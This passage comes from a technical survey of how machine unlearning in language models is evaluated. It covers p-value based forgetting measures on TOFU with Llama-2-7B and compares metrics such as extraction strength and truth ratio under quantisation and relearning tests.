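Their own measure uses only the words that carry the fact, which GPT-4o mini picks out, and compares the model's confidence in them with the base model's confidence before fine-tuning. A second set of unseen questions corrects for the general effects of fine-tuning. The result is a p-value, as in forget quality. On TOFU's 10% task with Llama-2-7B, the untouched model scored 1.0 × 10⁻³³, DPO 1.4 × 10⁻³², NPO 4.4 × 10⁻³¹ and SimNPO 1.4 × 10⁻³⁰, while the retrained model scored 1.0. When the p-values are converted into gaps, DPO covered about 2% of the distance from the untouched model to the retrained one, and SimNPO, the best method,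 covered about 5%.

These results are much bleaker than those of other experiments on TOFU, and the training may have been too weak. Gradient ascent, which normally makes a model forget far too much, also left it close to the untouched model. Miao and colleagues did not test AltPO.

Dorna and colleagues made the broadest comparison of measures. They tested twelve for what they call faithfulness, which is how well a measure separates models that had learnt the forget-set facts from models that hadn't. They then applied 4-bit rounding and relearning to about 400 models unlearned with eight methods, including AltPO, IdkPO and NPO. For each measure, they left out models that had lost more than 20% of their utility or did not qualify as unlearned by that measure.

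A measure loses points in the rounding test if it finds more knowledge after compression than before. For relearning, the researchers trained both the unlearned and the retrained models on the forget set and calculated

relearning score = change in the retrained model's result ÷ change in the unlearned model's result,

with a maximum of 1. The table gives half of the twelve measures.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Rounding | Relearning | Overall |
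|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of paraphrased text | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Probability of original answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Overlap in wording | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength was the most reliable metric. The truth ratio is the most faithful but does poorly on relearning, and forget quality is based on the truth ratio. Membership inference is also faithful, but compression alone can change its result.

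The ranking may not hold elsewhere. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeated the exercise with thirteen measures on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images as well as text. BLEU and ROUGE-L, which both measure shared wording, came first and second. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was the most faithful but less robust than the truth ratio.

The relearning column includes a control missing from the other relearning experiments, in which the retrained model gets the same training as the unlearned models. The score of 0.43 means that the retrained model's truth ratio typically moved less than half as far as an unlearned model's. Many models that seemed to have forgotten must therefore have kept something that helped them relearn. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, AltPO matched the retrained model's extraction strength of 0.06, but that was before any relearning. Dorna and colleagues pooled all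 eight methods, so their scores don't show whether AltPO models relearn faster or slower than the rest, but anyone could work this out from the models they have published.
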